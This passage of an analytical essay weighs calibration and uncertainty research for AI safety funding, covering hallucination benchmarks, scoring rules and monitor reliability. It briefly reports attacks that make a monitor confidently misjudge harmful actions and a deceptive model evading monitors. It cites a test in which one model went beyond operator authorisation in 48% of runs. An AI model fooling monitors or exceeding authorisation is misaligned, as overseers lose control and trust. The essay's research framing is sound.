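A field can be crowded overall and still have neglected parts. Another commenter on Leech's post explained that neglecting one line of work is fine if another can substitute for it, but not if both are necessary. Within uncertainty research, a probe and a method that compares repeated answers are partial substitutes, since both can flag a chatbot's likely mistakes. Neither shows whether a safety monitor is reliable unless somebody adapts it to the monitor and tests it there.

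The three parts below are often described as neglected, or would be natural places to look for neglect.

#### Calibration against adversaries

In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks thought the field as a whole was crowded but considered calibration against adversaries neglected. An attacker might look for wording that makes a model very confident in a false answer, or makes a monitor very confident that a harmful action is safe.

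The overviews provide some evidence that resistance to attack is still a small topic. Liang and colleagues record what each of the 17 earlier works tried to predict and which kinds of measure it covered. Their categories include whether an answer is correct, whether the source documents support it and whether the question was clear, but none covers resistance to attack. The 2025 UncertaiNLP organisers did not name it among their main topics either.

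*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a milder problem, how stable confidence estimates are under variations in language. If estimates shift when a user innocently rephrases a question, an attacker who can try thousands of phrasings should find it easier to distort them. But a method that handles ordinary rewording may still fail against an attacker who searches for its weaknesses.

Researchers may work on a subject even if an overview has no category for it, and security researchers may publish their work on it under other names. The 2022 claim that uncertainty research is neglected remains plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

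#### Questions beyond human knowledge

Calibration is easiest to measure when researchers have an answer key. Liang and colleagues explain that uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, so researchers usually evaluate an uncertainty score against the correctness of the answer. To tune its combined scores, the CVS Health package also requires a set of questions with ideal answers. Unless the user supplies another grading method, the original model grades its own responses against those answers.

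Alignment researchers would most like reliable uncertainty estimates for tasks where a model is better than any human expert. People need to know how far to trust the model's answers on these tasks, but nobody can mark enough of them to calculate a calibration error. Researchers can calibrate the model on questions that people can answer and hope that the result carries over. But a model that is well calibrated on school science might still be badly overconfident about a new theory in biology, and testing it on school questions would not reveal this.

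All but one of the 17 works that Liang and colleagues compare address correctness, and Abbasli and colleagues ran their own tests on standard question sets with reference answers. Such work can't directly show how well uncertainty quantification performs when no reference answer exists.

The gap may exist because the problem is hard, in which case extra money would do less good than the neglect suggests. Forecasting and mathematics offer partial ways around the difficulty. Forecasting questions have no known answer when the model responds, but the answer eventually becomes known. In mathematics, Liang and colleagues mention using language models to address the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. When a computer can check a proof step by step, researchers can compare a model's earlier confidence with the result, even if no human knew the answer beforehand.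 Most judgments about whether a plan is safe can't be checked in this way.

#### Evaluator uncertainty

In 2026 a doctoral student in Bayesian deep learning reported finding almost nothing about that subject in the AI safety literature. The student had assumed that making models estimate their uncertainty was safety work, but found that safety researchers mostly wrote about alignment, control, deception, misuse and dangerous capabilities.

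The student distinguished between whether a model can detect when it is likely to be wrong, which is the subject of most research on calibration and hallucination, and whether an evaluator can detect when its verdict on the model is unreliable. For example, a monitor trained to spot deception in chat might be used on an agent writing code, or might have been trained on too few examples of some behaviour to judge it. It could still report with high confidence that nothing was wrong. The student had found a few papers and workshops on calibration and the robustness of evaluations, but nobody who asked the second question directly.

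Calling uncertainty research neglected overstates the case. *Calibration Is Not Enough* cites a paper on uncertainty quantification for "LLM-as-a-judge", in which one language model grades another's answers. The CVS Health package lets a judge return "uncertain" instead of "correct" or "incorrect", and can combine the scores of several judges. The calls for proposals from Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute also touch on the topic.

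But the student's weaker claim, that the question gets far less attention than the model's own uncertainty, is fairly well supported. None of the 17 works that Liang and colleagues compare has an evaluator's verdict as its stated target. Existing work on judges also answers the question only partly. A judge that grades factual answers can be checked against an answer key, whereas a monitor looking for deception often has few confirmed cases to learn from, and a deceptive model may try to avoid creating more.

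Meanwhile, researchers are producing more test results that need this kind of scrutiny. Strauss and colleagues found that company research had become concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, and that both had accelerated notably. They also warned that many tests consist of known failures of older models, and so reveal little about new ones. The safety catalogue has 34 entries for capability evaluations alone, and notes that testers usually take few samples from a vast range of possible behaviour. Results from so few samples need an estimate of their reliability, but no agenda in the catalogue is devoted to providing one.

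Research on uncertainty in evaluators, such as judges and monitors, therefore seems more neglected than uncertainty research as a whole. This could change quickly, because hundreds of researchers already know the relevant methods and could apply them to evaluators. An alignment funder might achieve more by paying some of them to switch to this topic than by training new people or supporting another general method for detecting a chatbot's mistakes.

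## Will companies solve the problem for commercial reasons?

Companies will probably fix much of the overconfidence their customers can see, but results from 2026 suggest they won't do it steadily. On one independent test of factual knowledge, Google's models almost stopped giving wrong answers when they didn't know the right one. OpenAI's models got much worse and then recovered, and Anthropic's hardly changed. Commercial pressure is weakest for answers customers can't check, which is where alignment researchers most want good uncertainty estimates.

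### Why reliability should sell

A wrong answer can cost a customer money, so customers should be willing to pay more for a model that makes fewer errors or flags the answers they need to check. For example, chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and some lawyers have cited them. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court ordered attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations to pay more than $110,000 in sanctions. Law firms therefore have good reason to want a model that omits a citation when its confidence is low.

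In that case, though, the attorneys paid, not the company that made the chatbot. A developer loses money only if customers leave, demand a lower price or sue successfully. The eightfold rise also suggests that lawyers kept relying on chatbots despite a year of embarrassing cases, although part of the rise may reflect wider use or better tracking.

Competition could add to the pressure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that companies increasingly have to compete on cost, reliability and real-world usefulness. If two models are equally capable, a buyer may well choose the one that makes fewer things up.

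OpenAI seems to think that buyers care about hallucination rates. Its launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 reported a rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that OpenAI had changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, then restored the originals. The improvement may be real under either pair of figures, but buyers can't easily judge numbers that the seller calculates and revises.

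The commercial argument works best for forecasting, where the product is a probability. If a company sold 200 forecasts at 90% confidence and only 150 of the events happened, any customer who kept records would notice. A trader who used the forecasts to buy contracts at 90 cents, each paying $1 if the event occurred, would lose an average of 15 cents per contract. The seller has to be well calibrated to stay in business, so an alignment grant would add little.

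Customers can check forecasts this way only if there are many forecasts and the events resolve soon, so they can't check a single forecast about a catastrophe in 2045. Commercial demand might therefore replace some of the money that Coefficient Giving withdrew from forecasting, but mostly for short-term questions. And a model that forecasts elections well may still be bad at predicting whether its own code works.

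### How the 2026 models score

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced an independent test of whether models recognise the gaps in their knowledge. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

The test produces two figures that are easy to confuse. The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its net score is 50 and its hallucination rate is 25%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% but would be useless. Neither figure fully measures calibration,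 because neither uses the model's stated confidence.

The table compares hallucination rates over 2026. The January figures come from VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, those for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from a September post by Artificial Analysis (2026), and the rest from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Company | January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
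| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 88% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon) |
| OpenAI | 51% (GPT-5.1) | 92% (GPT-5.6 Sol), then 51% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 58% (Claude Opus 4.5) | about 57% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The last figure is calculated from Fable 5.2's scores. It got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong, out of the 21% it did not get right.

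Google's result shows how fast a company can change this behaviour, and OpenAI's results show that a company can also let it get worse. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed to give the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of declining. GPT-6 Astra cut that rate to 51% while getting slightly more questions right. OpenAI's own figures for the two models, 12.2% and 4.2%, are much lower, but they are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis leaves right answers out of the denominator, which makes its rates higher.

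The best net score rose from 13 in January to 67 with Fable 5.2, mostly because accuracy improved. The January leader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 54% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. With that same hallucination rate, Fable 5.2 would still have scored about 60, so roughly 47 points of the 54-point gain came from higher accuracy and only about seven from guessing less. The comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October and removed those that had become too easy. Still, companies have a strong commercial reason to make models more knowledgeable, and this can raise scores on this kind of test even if the models remain almost as likely to guess when they lack the answer.

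### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes a huge market for a chatbot that doesn't make things up. Yet by its account, the industry had only moderately reduced such failures three years after ChatGPT's release. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

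Errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns from a very large collection of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof relies on the fact that a model that writes only valid statements can also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so writing is at least as hard as judging. Under the paper's assumptions, the error rate in writing is at least roughly twice the error rate in judging.

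A model could avoid many of these errors by saying "I don't know", and developers could teach it to do so in later training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit for abstaining, but might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a made-up claim.

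Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to set the penalty for errors to match. For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess has this expected score:

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The result is zero when *p* equals *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* is above *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, a guess has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain and score 0. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under ordinary grading, the 60% guess has an expected score of 0.6 points, so the model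 should always make it.

OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy. But if a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. If an error lost three points, they would score −201 and −56. A model that declined every question would score 0, which is higher than either model's score under both penalties.

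Researchers had already proposed penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mainly add that the instructions should state the penalty, and that it should apply in the mainstream tests developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. If the penalty is hidden, the instructions don't show how cautious a model should be, and a cautious model will beat less cautious ones under some scoring rules and lose to them under others.

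The argument shows how a model would behave if it only maximised its score, but not how much benchmark scores influence companies' training decisions. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A company can also penalise errors in its own training and accept a slightly lower public score, as OpenAI apparently did with gpt-5-thinking-mini. Companies do have an incentive to let models guess, but they can resist it if enough customers want caution.

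### Users and computing costs

Users may not want caution, or may not notice it. Many developers train models on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Suppose one chatbot declines three of ten questions, and another answers all ten but gets two of the three that the first declined wrong. A user who never checks the answers will probably prefer the second chatbot.

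The effect is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and similar methods reduce some false statements, such as conspiracy theories. Customers also differ. A law firm that has to pay for its mistakes should value abstention more than someone settling an argument with a friend, so we can expect specialist products to become cautious sooner than general chatbots.

A second objection is that estimating uncertainty takes computing power. OpenAI replies that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is. The newest results fit this. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had a hallucination rate of 8% in Artificial Analysis' test, and only Google's two models had lower rates. But a model can easily get a low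 rate by declining most questions.

Some of the more informative methods are expensive. Asking a model the same question ten times costs about ten times as much as asking once. Suppose an answer costs one cent, and repeated sampling catches an error that would otherwise affect one answer in 100. The extra nine cents saves the customer an average of $1 per answer if the error would cost $100, but only one cent if it would cost $1. A company might therefore offer the method for legal filings and leave it out of a free chatbot.

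### Have the tests changed?

The leading tests have only partly changed. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (November 2026), Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, still calls the problem "industry-wide". Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking, is a partial exception because it takes hallucination into account.

The January version of the index gave 6.25% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 6.25% to avoiding hallucination. The October version (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives 10% to accuracy and 5% to avoiding hallucination. The test's total weight therefore rose from 12.5% to 15%, but the weight on avoiding hallucination, the part that rewards abstention, fell.

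Even a 5% weight is enough to discourage guessing on that test. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would be right 30% of the time if it guessed on the other 40. If it declines those 40, it gets 6 points on the index for accuracy and the full 5 for avoiding hallucination, for a total of 11. If it guesses on them all, it gets 72 right, which is worth 7.2 points. But the remaining 28 are now wrong answers rather than declined questions, so it gets nothing for avoiding hallucination and scores 3.8 points lower than if it had declined.

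The rest of the index gives models much less reason to abstain. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how each part is scored. HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, counts for 10% and uses right-or-wrong grading. The same guesses there would add 1.2 points at no risk. The original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, also reports calibration error, based on the confidence models were asked to state, but as a separate figure that did not affect accuracy. In the index's main coding tests, a failed attempt scores no worse than no attempt, so the change that Kalai and colleagues wanted for SWE-bench has not been made there.

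Artificial Analysis' more specialised Decision Index does let models abstain, on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It also checks whether a model's decision stays the same when testers reword or reorder the options. Test designers can add abstention to an existing exam, but a ranking of "decision models" probably influences sales less than the main index does.

The choice of penalty can determine which of the newest models looks best. Voss reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had not yet released, had a hallucination rate of 4.2% and got at least 45% of the AA-Omniscience questions right. The table uses 45%, so Carbon's true scores could be higher. The table also assumes that neither model would behave differently if the penalty changed.

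| Points lost per error | Matching confidence threshold | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 79 | at least 45 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | at least 43 |
| 3 | 75% | about 43 | at least 38 |
| 9 | 90% | about −29 | at least 24 |

Fable 5.2 is ahead of Carbon when the penalty for an error is one point, as in Artificial Analysis's net score, but Carbon is far ahead when the penalty is nine points. A customer who can easily check answers might sensibly prefer Fable 5.2, and one who can't might prefer Carbon. Someone who looks only at an overall ranking would not see this difference.

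### Problems that decision-makers can see

If companies have reason to fix a problem, alignment researchers might do better to leave it to them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, makes a stronger version of this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while such a problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may deploy the system anyway.

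Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to reduce existential risk and may even increase it, because solving them removes a reason to delay deployment. Suppose an advanced system will be ready in three years, but its invented facts would keep it off the market for another two. Suppose also that researchers need five years to learn how to detect hidden goals. If somebody fixes the invented facts early, the system goes into use two years before anyone can check its goals. Dai therefore recommends making illegible problems legible, which is almost as good as solving them. Researchers and funders may also overlook illegible problems, which makes those problems more likely to be neglected.

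Several replies to the post question whether visible problems stop deployment. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Another distrusted any argument that people should not make a good change because others might respond badly to it. Dai answered that the usual case against advancing AI capabilities has the same form. Dai also describes a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving a legible problem can be a necessary step towards solving a less legible one. This could apply to uncertainty research if methods developed on factual questions later help researchers build monitors.

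Overconfidence about checkable facts is highly legible. Courts punish lawyers who rely on models' false claims, and OpenAI advertises its progress in reducing them. But the problem has not stopped companies from releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol with a hallucination rate of 92%, then GPT-6 Astra with a rate of 51%. Since overconfidence was not delaying releases, fixing it can't bring them forward by much, although it might speed up adoption by hospitals or law firms that are waiting for fewer errors. Dai's argument therefore gives alignment funders a good reason to leave this work to companies, but only a weak reason to think the work is harmful.

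Other kinds of overconfidence, such as a monitor's misplaced certainty that an agent's work is safe, are much harder to see. Progress on the visible kind could even make this problem worse, because a user who finds a chatbot reliable about dates and court cases may stop checking its judgment on subjects where it is still overconfident. Another commenter on Dai's post similarly worried that people often make illegible problems worse while solving legible ones, and gave RLHF as the main example.

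An incident can expose a hidden problem and lead a company to act on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, prompted by an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its operators authorised. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI advertised this result, but it acted on the problem only after something had gone wrong.

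### What no customer pays for

Customers pay to avoid their own losses, but a model's errors can also hurt other people. Suppose, using Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, that a right answer is worth $1 to the customer and a wrong one costs them $3. The customer wants the model to answer whenever it is at least 75% confident. If each wrong answer also costs outsiders $6, the total cost is $9 and the model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. A company that serves its customer perfectly will still sell a model that answers at 80% confidence. Liability law could correct this by making the company or its customer compensate the outsiders, but only where victims can trace the harm to the model.

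Customers also have little reason to pay more for good confidence estimates on questions that nobody can check. They can't tell which of two models is better calibrated, so the seller of the worse one loses no business. This problem will affect more of AI systems' output as they take on work that human experts can't judge.

Individual developers have little commercial reason to improve the scoring of public tests, because every company would benefit and none could keep the benefit to itself. Until the tests change, a developer whose model abstains more often than its rivals' models may fall in the rankings. Artificial Analysis has made some of these improvements as a business, so the work does not always need charitable funding. But a small grant to rewrite the scoring of a popular coding or science test could influence many developers at once, and would probably achieve more than paying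 for another method of detecting hallucinations.

Companies may have the least commercial incentive to estimate how far their own safety tests can be trusted. A company that can advertise a 0% failure rate on a test gains little by adding that the true rate could be higher. Companies have some reason to care, because a serious accident could ruin them and large customers may ask for better evidence. But studying a test's reliability costs money, and in a launch announcement the findings could only make a good result look less certain.

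## Does better calibration advance safety more than general capability?

Calibration in the narrow sense, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, seems to help safety more than capability. But a perfectly calibrated model may still give users no way to tell which of its answers are wrong, and fixing this often makes the model more capable too.

This question affects how much priority uncertainty quantification deserves, because work that mainly makes models more capable may increase the risk its funders want to reduce. Suppose a better way of estimating confidence cuts an agent's serious mistakes per task by 20%, but makes the agent so useful that companies give it twice as many tasks. The total number of serious mistakes then rises by 60%.

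### What the Brier score combines

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On yes-or-no questions, the score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happens when the model states that probability. Resolution measures how far those frequencies spread around the overall average, so it is high when the model separates likely events from unlikely ones. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the questions, and is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if half the answers are yes.

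Suppose model A assigns 50% to every such question. It is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so it scores 0.25. Model B assigns either 90% or 10% and is right 80% of the time. It is miscalibrated by 10 points, but it gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. Anyone with a record of B's results could correct its probabilities to 80% and 20%, which would improve the score to 0.16. Improving B's resolution is harder, because B would have to get better at predicting which answers are yes.

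*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to model A. Agents attempted 100 difficult software repairs, and a second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that each repair worked. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the repairs worked. A standard rescaling of the estimates cut the calibration error from 42 points to 1.

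Rescaling leaves the estimates in the same order, though, and that order did little to separate successful repairs from failed ones. A randomly chosen successful repair would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one only about 58% of the time (an AUC of about 0.58), compared with 50% for guessing. A manager could learn from the rescaled estimates that about a third of the repairs work, but would get little help in choosing which ones to check.

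Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs. With GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered confidence about equally for good and bad repairs. With Claude Opus 4.5, it lowered confidence more for bad repairs, and AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information and gave the repair 25%, and it did fail. Here the better estimate came from better code review, and an agent that can find such a bug can probably help fix it.

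### The 2024 correlations

*Safetywashing* tested 26 chat models and 27 base models, which lack the later training that turns models into assistants. These were open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers gave each model one capability score by putting its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning on a common scale and combining them, with more weight on the tests that best separated the models. This combination, called the first principal component, accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. The researchers then compared how each safety benchmark ranked the models with how the capability score ranked them. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with the capability score.

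They correlated calibration with accuracy on the same test instead of with the capability score. They measured calibration by the Brier score and by root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. They reversed both measures, so a positive correlation means that more accurate models did better.

The table shows chat models' results on MMLU (a broad exam of academic subjects), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Temperature tuning uses a single setting to adjust a model's confidence across all its answers.

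| Test | Brier score | RMS calibration error | RMS calibration error after temperature tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.96 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| PIQA | 0.99 | 0.48 | −0.07 |
| MedQA | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The Brier score follows accuracy so closely because accurate models have few errors to be uncertain about. A model that is right 95% of the time and always claims 100% confidence scores 0.05 (lower is better), while a perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence scores 0.24. The researchers say that the Brier score may isolate calibration when comparing methods on one model, but is highly misleading across models. They recommend RMS calibration error for both comparisons.

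RMS calibration error is much less correlated with accuracy, though the result is less clear-cut than the MMLU figure suggests. The researchers called correlations below 0.40 low, and the PIQA correlation falls below that only after tuning.

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, drew a practical lesson from these results. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve, and to leave the others to capabilities researchers. One of their reasons is that if AI begins to automate AI research, developers may have little computing power to spare for safety, and shouldn't spend it on goals that amount to making models smarter. The advice favours calibration, as long as nobody measures it by the Brier score. But it doesn't establish that calibration is important. *Safetywashing* mentions that most arguments against calibration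 work are that it is too easy or doesn't matter enough, and a correlation can't settle either point.

### Is a low correlation a sign of safety value?

A correlation across models shows whether a property has tended to improve along with capability, but not whether work on that property would make models more capable, which funders also need to know. For example, calibration might be unrelated to accuracy across 26 models because only some developers worked on it, and a new method could still improve both.

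A commenter on the post by adamk and colleagues thought that the correlations reflected the history of AI more than the properties of the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable, and they have probably also had more safety work. If developers began removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, capability and safety on weapons tests would start to rise together. Someone could also lower a correlation on purpose by including more models with extra safety training. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and tests, but defended them as a practical starting point. Another commenter pointed out that a developer can't advertise much progress on a benchmark where scores barely change, even if the correlation is high.

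Small samples add to the problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. The share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with its MMLU score across the first nine models, but 0.16 across 20 models. *Safetywashing* covered more models, but eight of its 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen1.5, so the sample was far from 26 independent cases.

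A property can also be unrelated to both capability and safety, as a preference for British spelling probably is. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks, found that tests labelled as measuring refusal, safety detection or bias often ranked models differently from other tests with the same label. That may be because safety has many parts. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warned that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Lowering calibration error likewise reduces harm only if somebody acts on the model's confidence.

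### Newer models and reasoning training

If calibration improved automatically with each generation of models, alignment funders could leave it alone. The results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports each model's accuracy and RMS calibration error. In August 2025, the least accurate model got 2.7% right and had a calibration error of 89 points, while the most accurate got 25.3% right and had a calibration error of 50. Much of this drop in calibration error may reflect higher accuracy, as it did for the small models tested on school science and common misconceptions.

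The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures for February 2026. The top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 45.9% of the questions correctly, but its calibration error was still 50 points. Mistakes in the answer key may inflate the measured calibration error, since an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

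Models of similar accuracy can have very different calibration errors. On the August 2025 leaderboard, two models with accuracies of about 19% and 20% had calibration errors of 39 and 34 points, while two others, at about 18% and 22%, had errors of 71 and 72. Ability can't explain such a large gap, so the developers' training choices probably do.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests 15 models on 200 questions. Larger models and those using more reasoning effort generally scored better, but newer models did not always beat older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on every type of question. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so larger models may have scored better partly because they were more accurate.

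The most encouraging result comes from a narrow task, telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was overconfident by only 0.1 points. But the same model nearly always guessed when it lacked an answer on Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, so good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee sensible abstention on another.

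*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to predict whether they could solve 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. All the models were overconfident. Predictions improved with capability among Claude models, but not among Llama or GPT models. On longer software tasks, reasoning models' predictions were no better than those of other models, and sometimes worse.

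Reasoning training may worsen calibration. Developers usually reward a model for correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as mathematics, regardless of how confident the model is. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models' confidence and overconfidence both grew during this training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, but that later training and step-by-step reasoning could each undo this calibration.

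These findings support treating calibration as safety work. A kind of training that makes models better at mathematics has made their calibration worse, so more capability won't necessarily improve calibration. *RL-ARC* (2026) notes that training a model directly for calibration often lowers its reasoning performance. Where it does, companies have a reason to avoid such training, and a grant could make more difference.

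The drawbacks of improving calibration may be disappearing, however, which would give companies much less reason to refuse it. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a way to get better-calibrated verdicts from models that grade other models' work. The method made older models less accurate, but not recent flagship models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents an extra training step that improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers across 16 benchmarks.

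Some of these fixes also improve capability. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares a new training method with GRPO, a common training method. On problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, the new method raised a small model's AUC from 0.54 to 0.79. The paper calls this better calibration, but AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With extra computation on each problem, the model's accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 contests was 38%, compared with 33% under GRPO. We should expect gains like this, because a model that is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones can produce many answers and keep the one it is most confident in.

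### When calibration makes agents more capable

Even calibration in the narrow sense can make an agent more effective. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that an agent may follow a flawed plan through many later steps if it misjudges when to act alone and when to get help.

Barkan and colleagues tested the effect on decisions by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model had a 50% chance of being able to complete it, so accepting every contract would break even on average. Several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures to accept fewer contracts, and their profits rose a lot, although they became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete.

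Suppose, for example, that a model has a 70% chance of success on each of 50 contracts and a 30% chance on each of another 50, but overestimates both chances by 30 points. It thinks it will probably succeed on each contract, so it accepts all 100 and breaks even on average. With corrected estimates, it would accept only the better 50 and earn an average of $20. The correction makes the model a more capable business agent without making it better at programming or at telling easy contracts from hard ones.

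Better calibration is a concern if someone uses the agent to do harm, or if the agent has harmful goals of its own. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, in which a failed action can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict its failures is more dangerous. They think overconfidence currently limits the risk from several kinds of misalignment, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

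An ordinary agent with the same ability would cause fewer accidents, because it could stop before an action it was likely to get wrong. The balance between these effects depends partly on who receives the estimate. An operator can rescale a monitor's confidence from outside, as Kaddour and colleagues did with their reviewing agent, without telling the agent under review anything about its own chances of success. Training the agent itself to be calibrated helps whoever directs it, including an attacker. Funders who want differential progress therefore have a reason to prefer work on monitors. They could also ask researchers to test each method on a fixed model and report calibration error, AUC and accuracy separately, so that a gain in capability isn't mistaken for a gain in calibration.

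## Is calibrated uncertainty a building block of honesty?

Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, but methods for measuring a model's confidence can help people check whether the model reports it honestly. Supporters of uncertainty research often make the stronger claim that a model must learn to judge its own answers before it can be honest about them. If they are right, funding calibration research also funds part of the work on honesty, which Woodside and Hendrycks rated above uncertainty research in 2022.

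### From belief to honest confidence

The argument runs as follows:

1. An honest speaker says what they believe.
2. Beliefs come in degrees. Someone may be nearly certain that a shop opens on Mondays and only fairly sure that it opens on Sundays.
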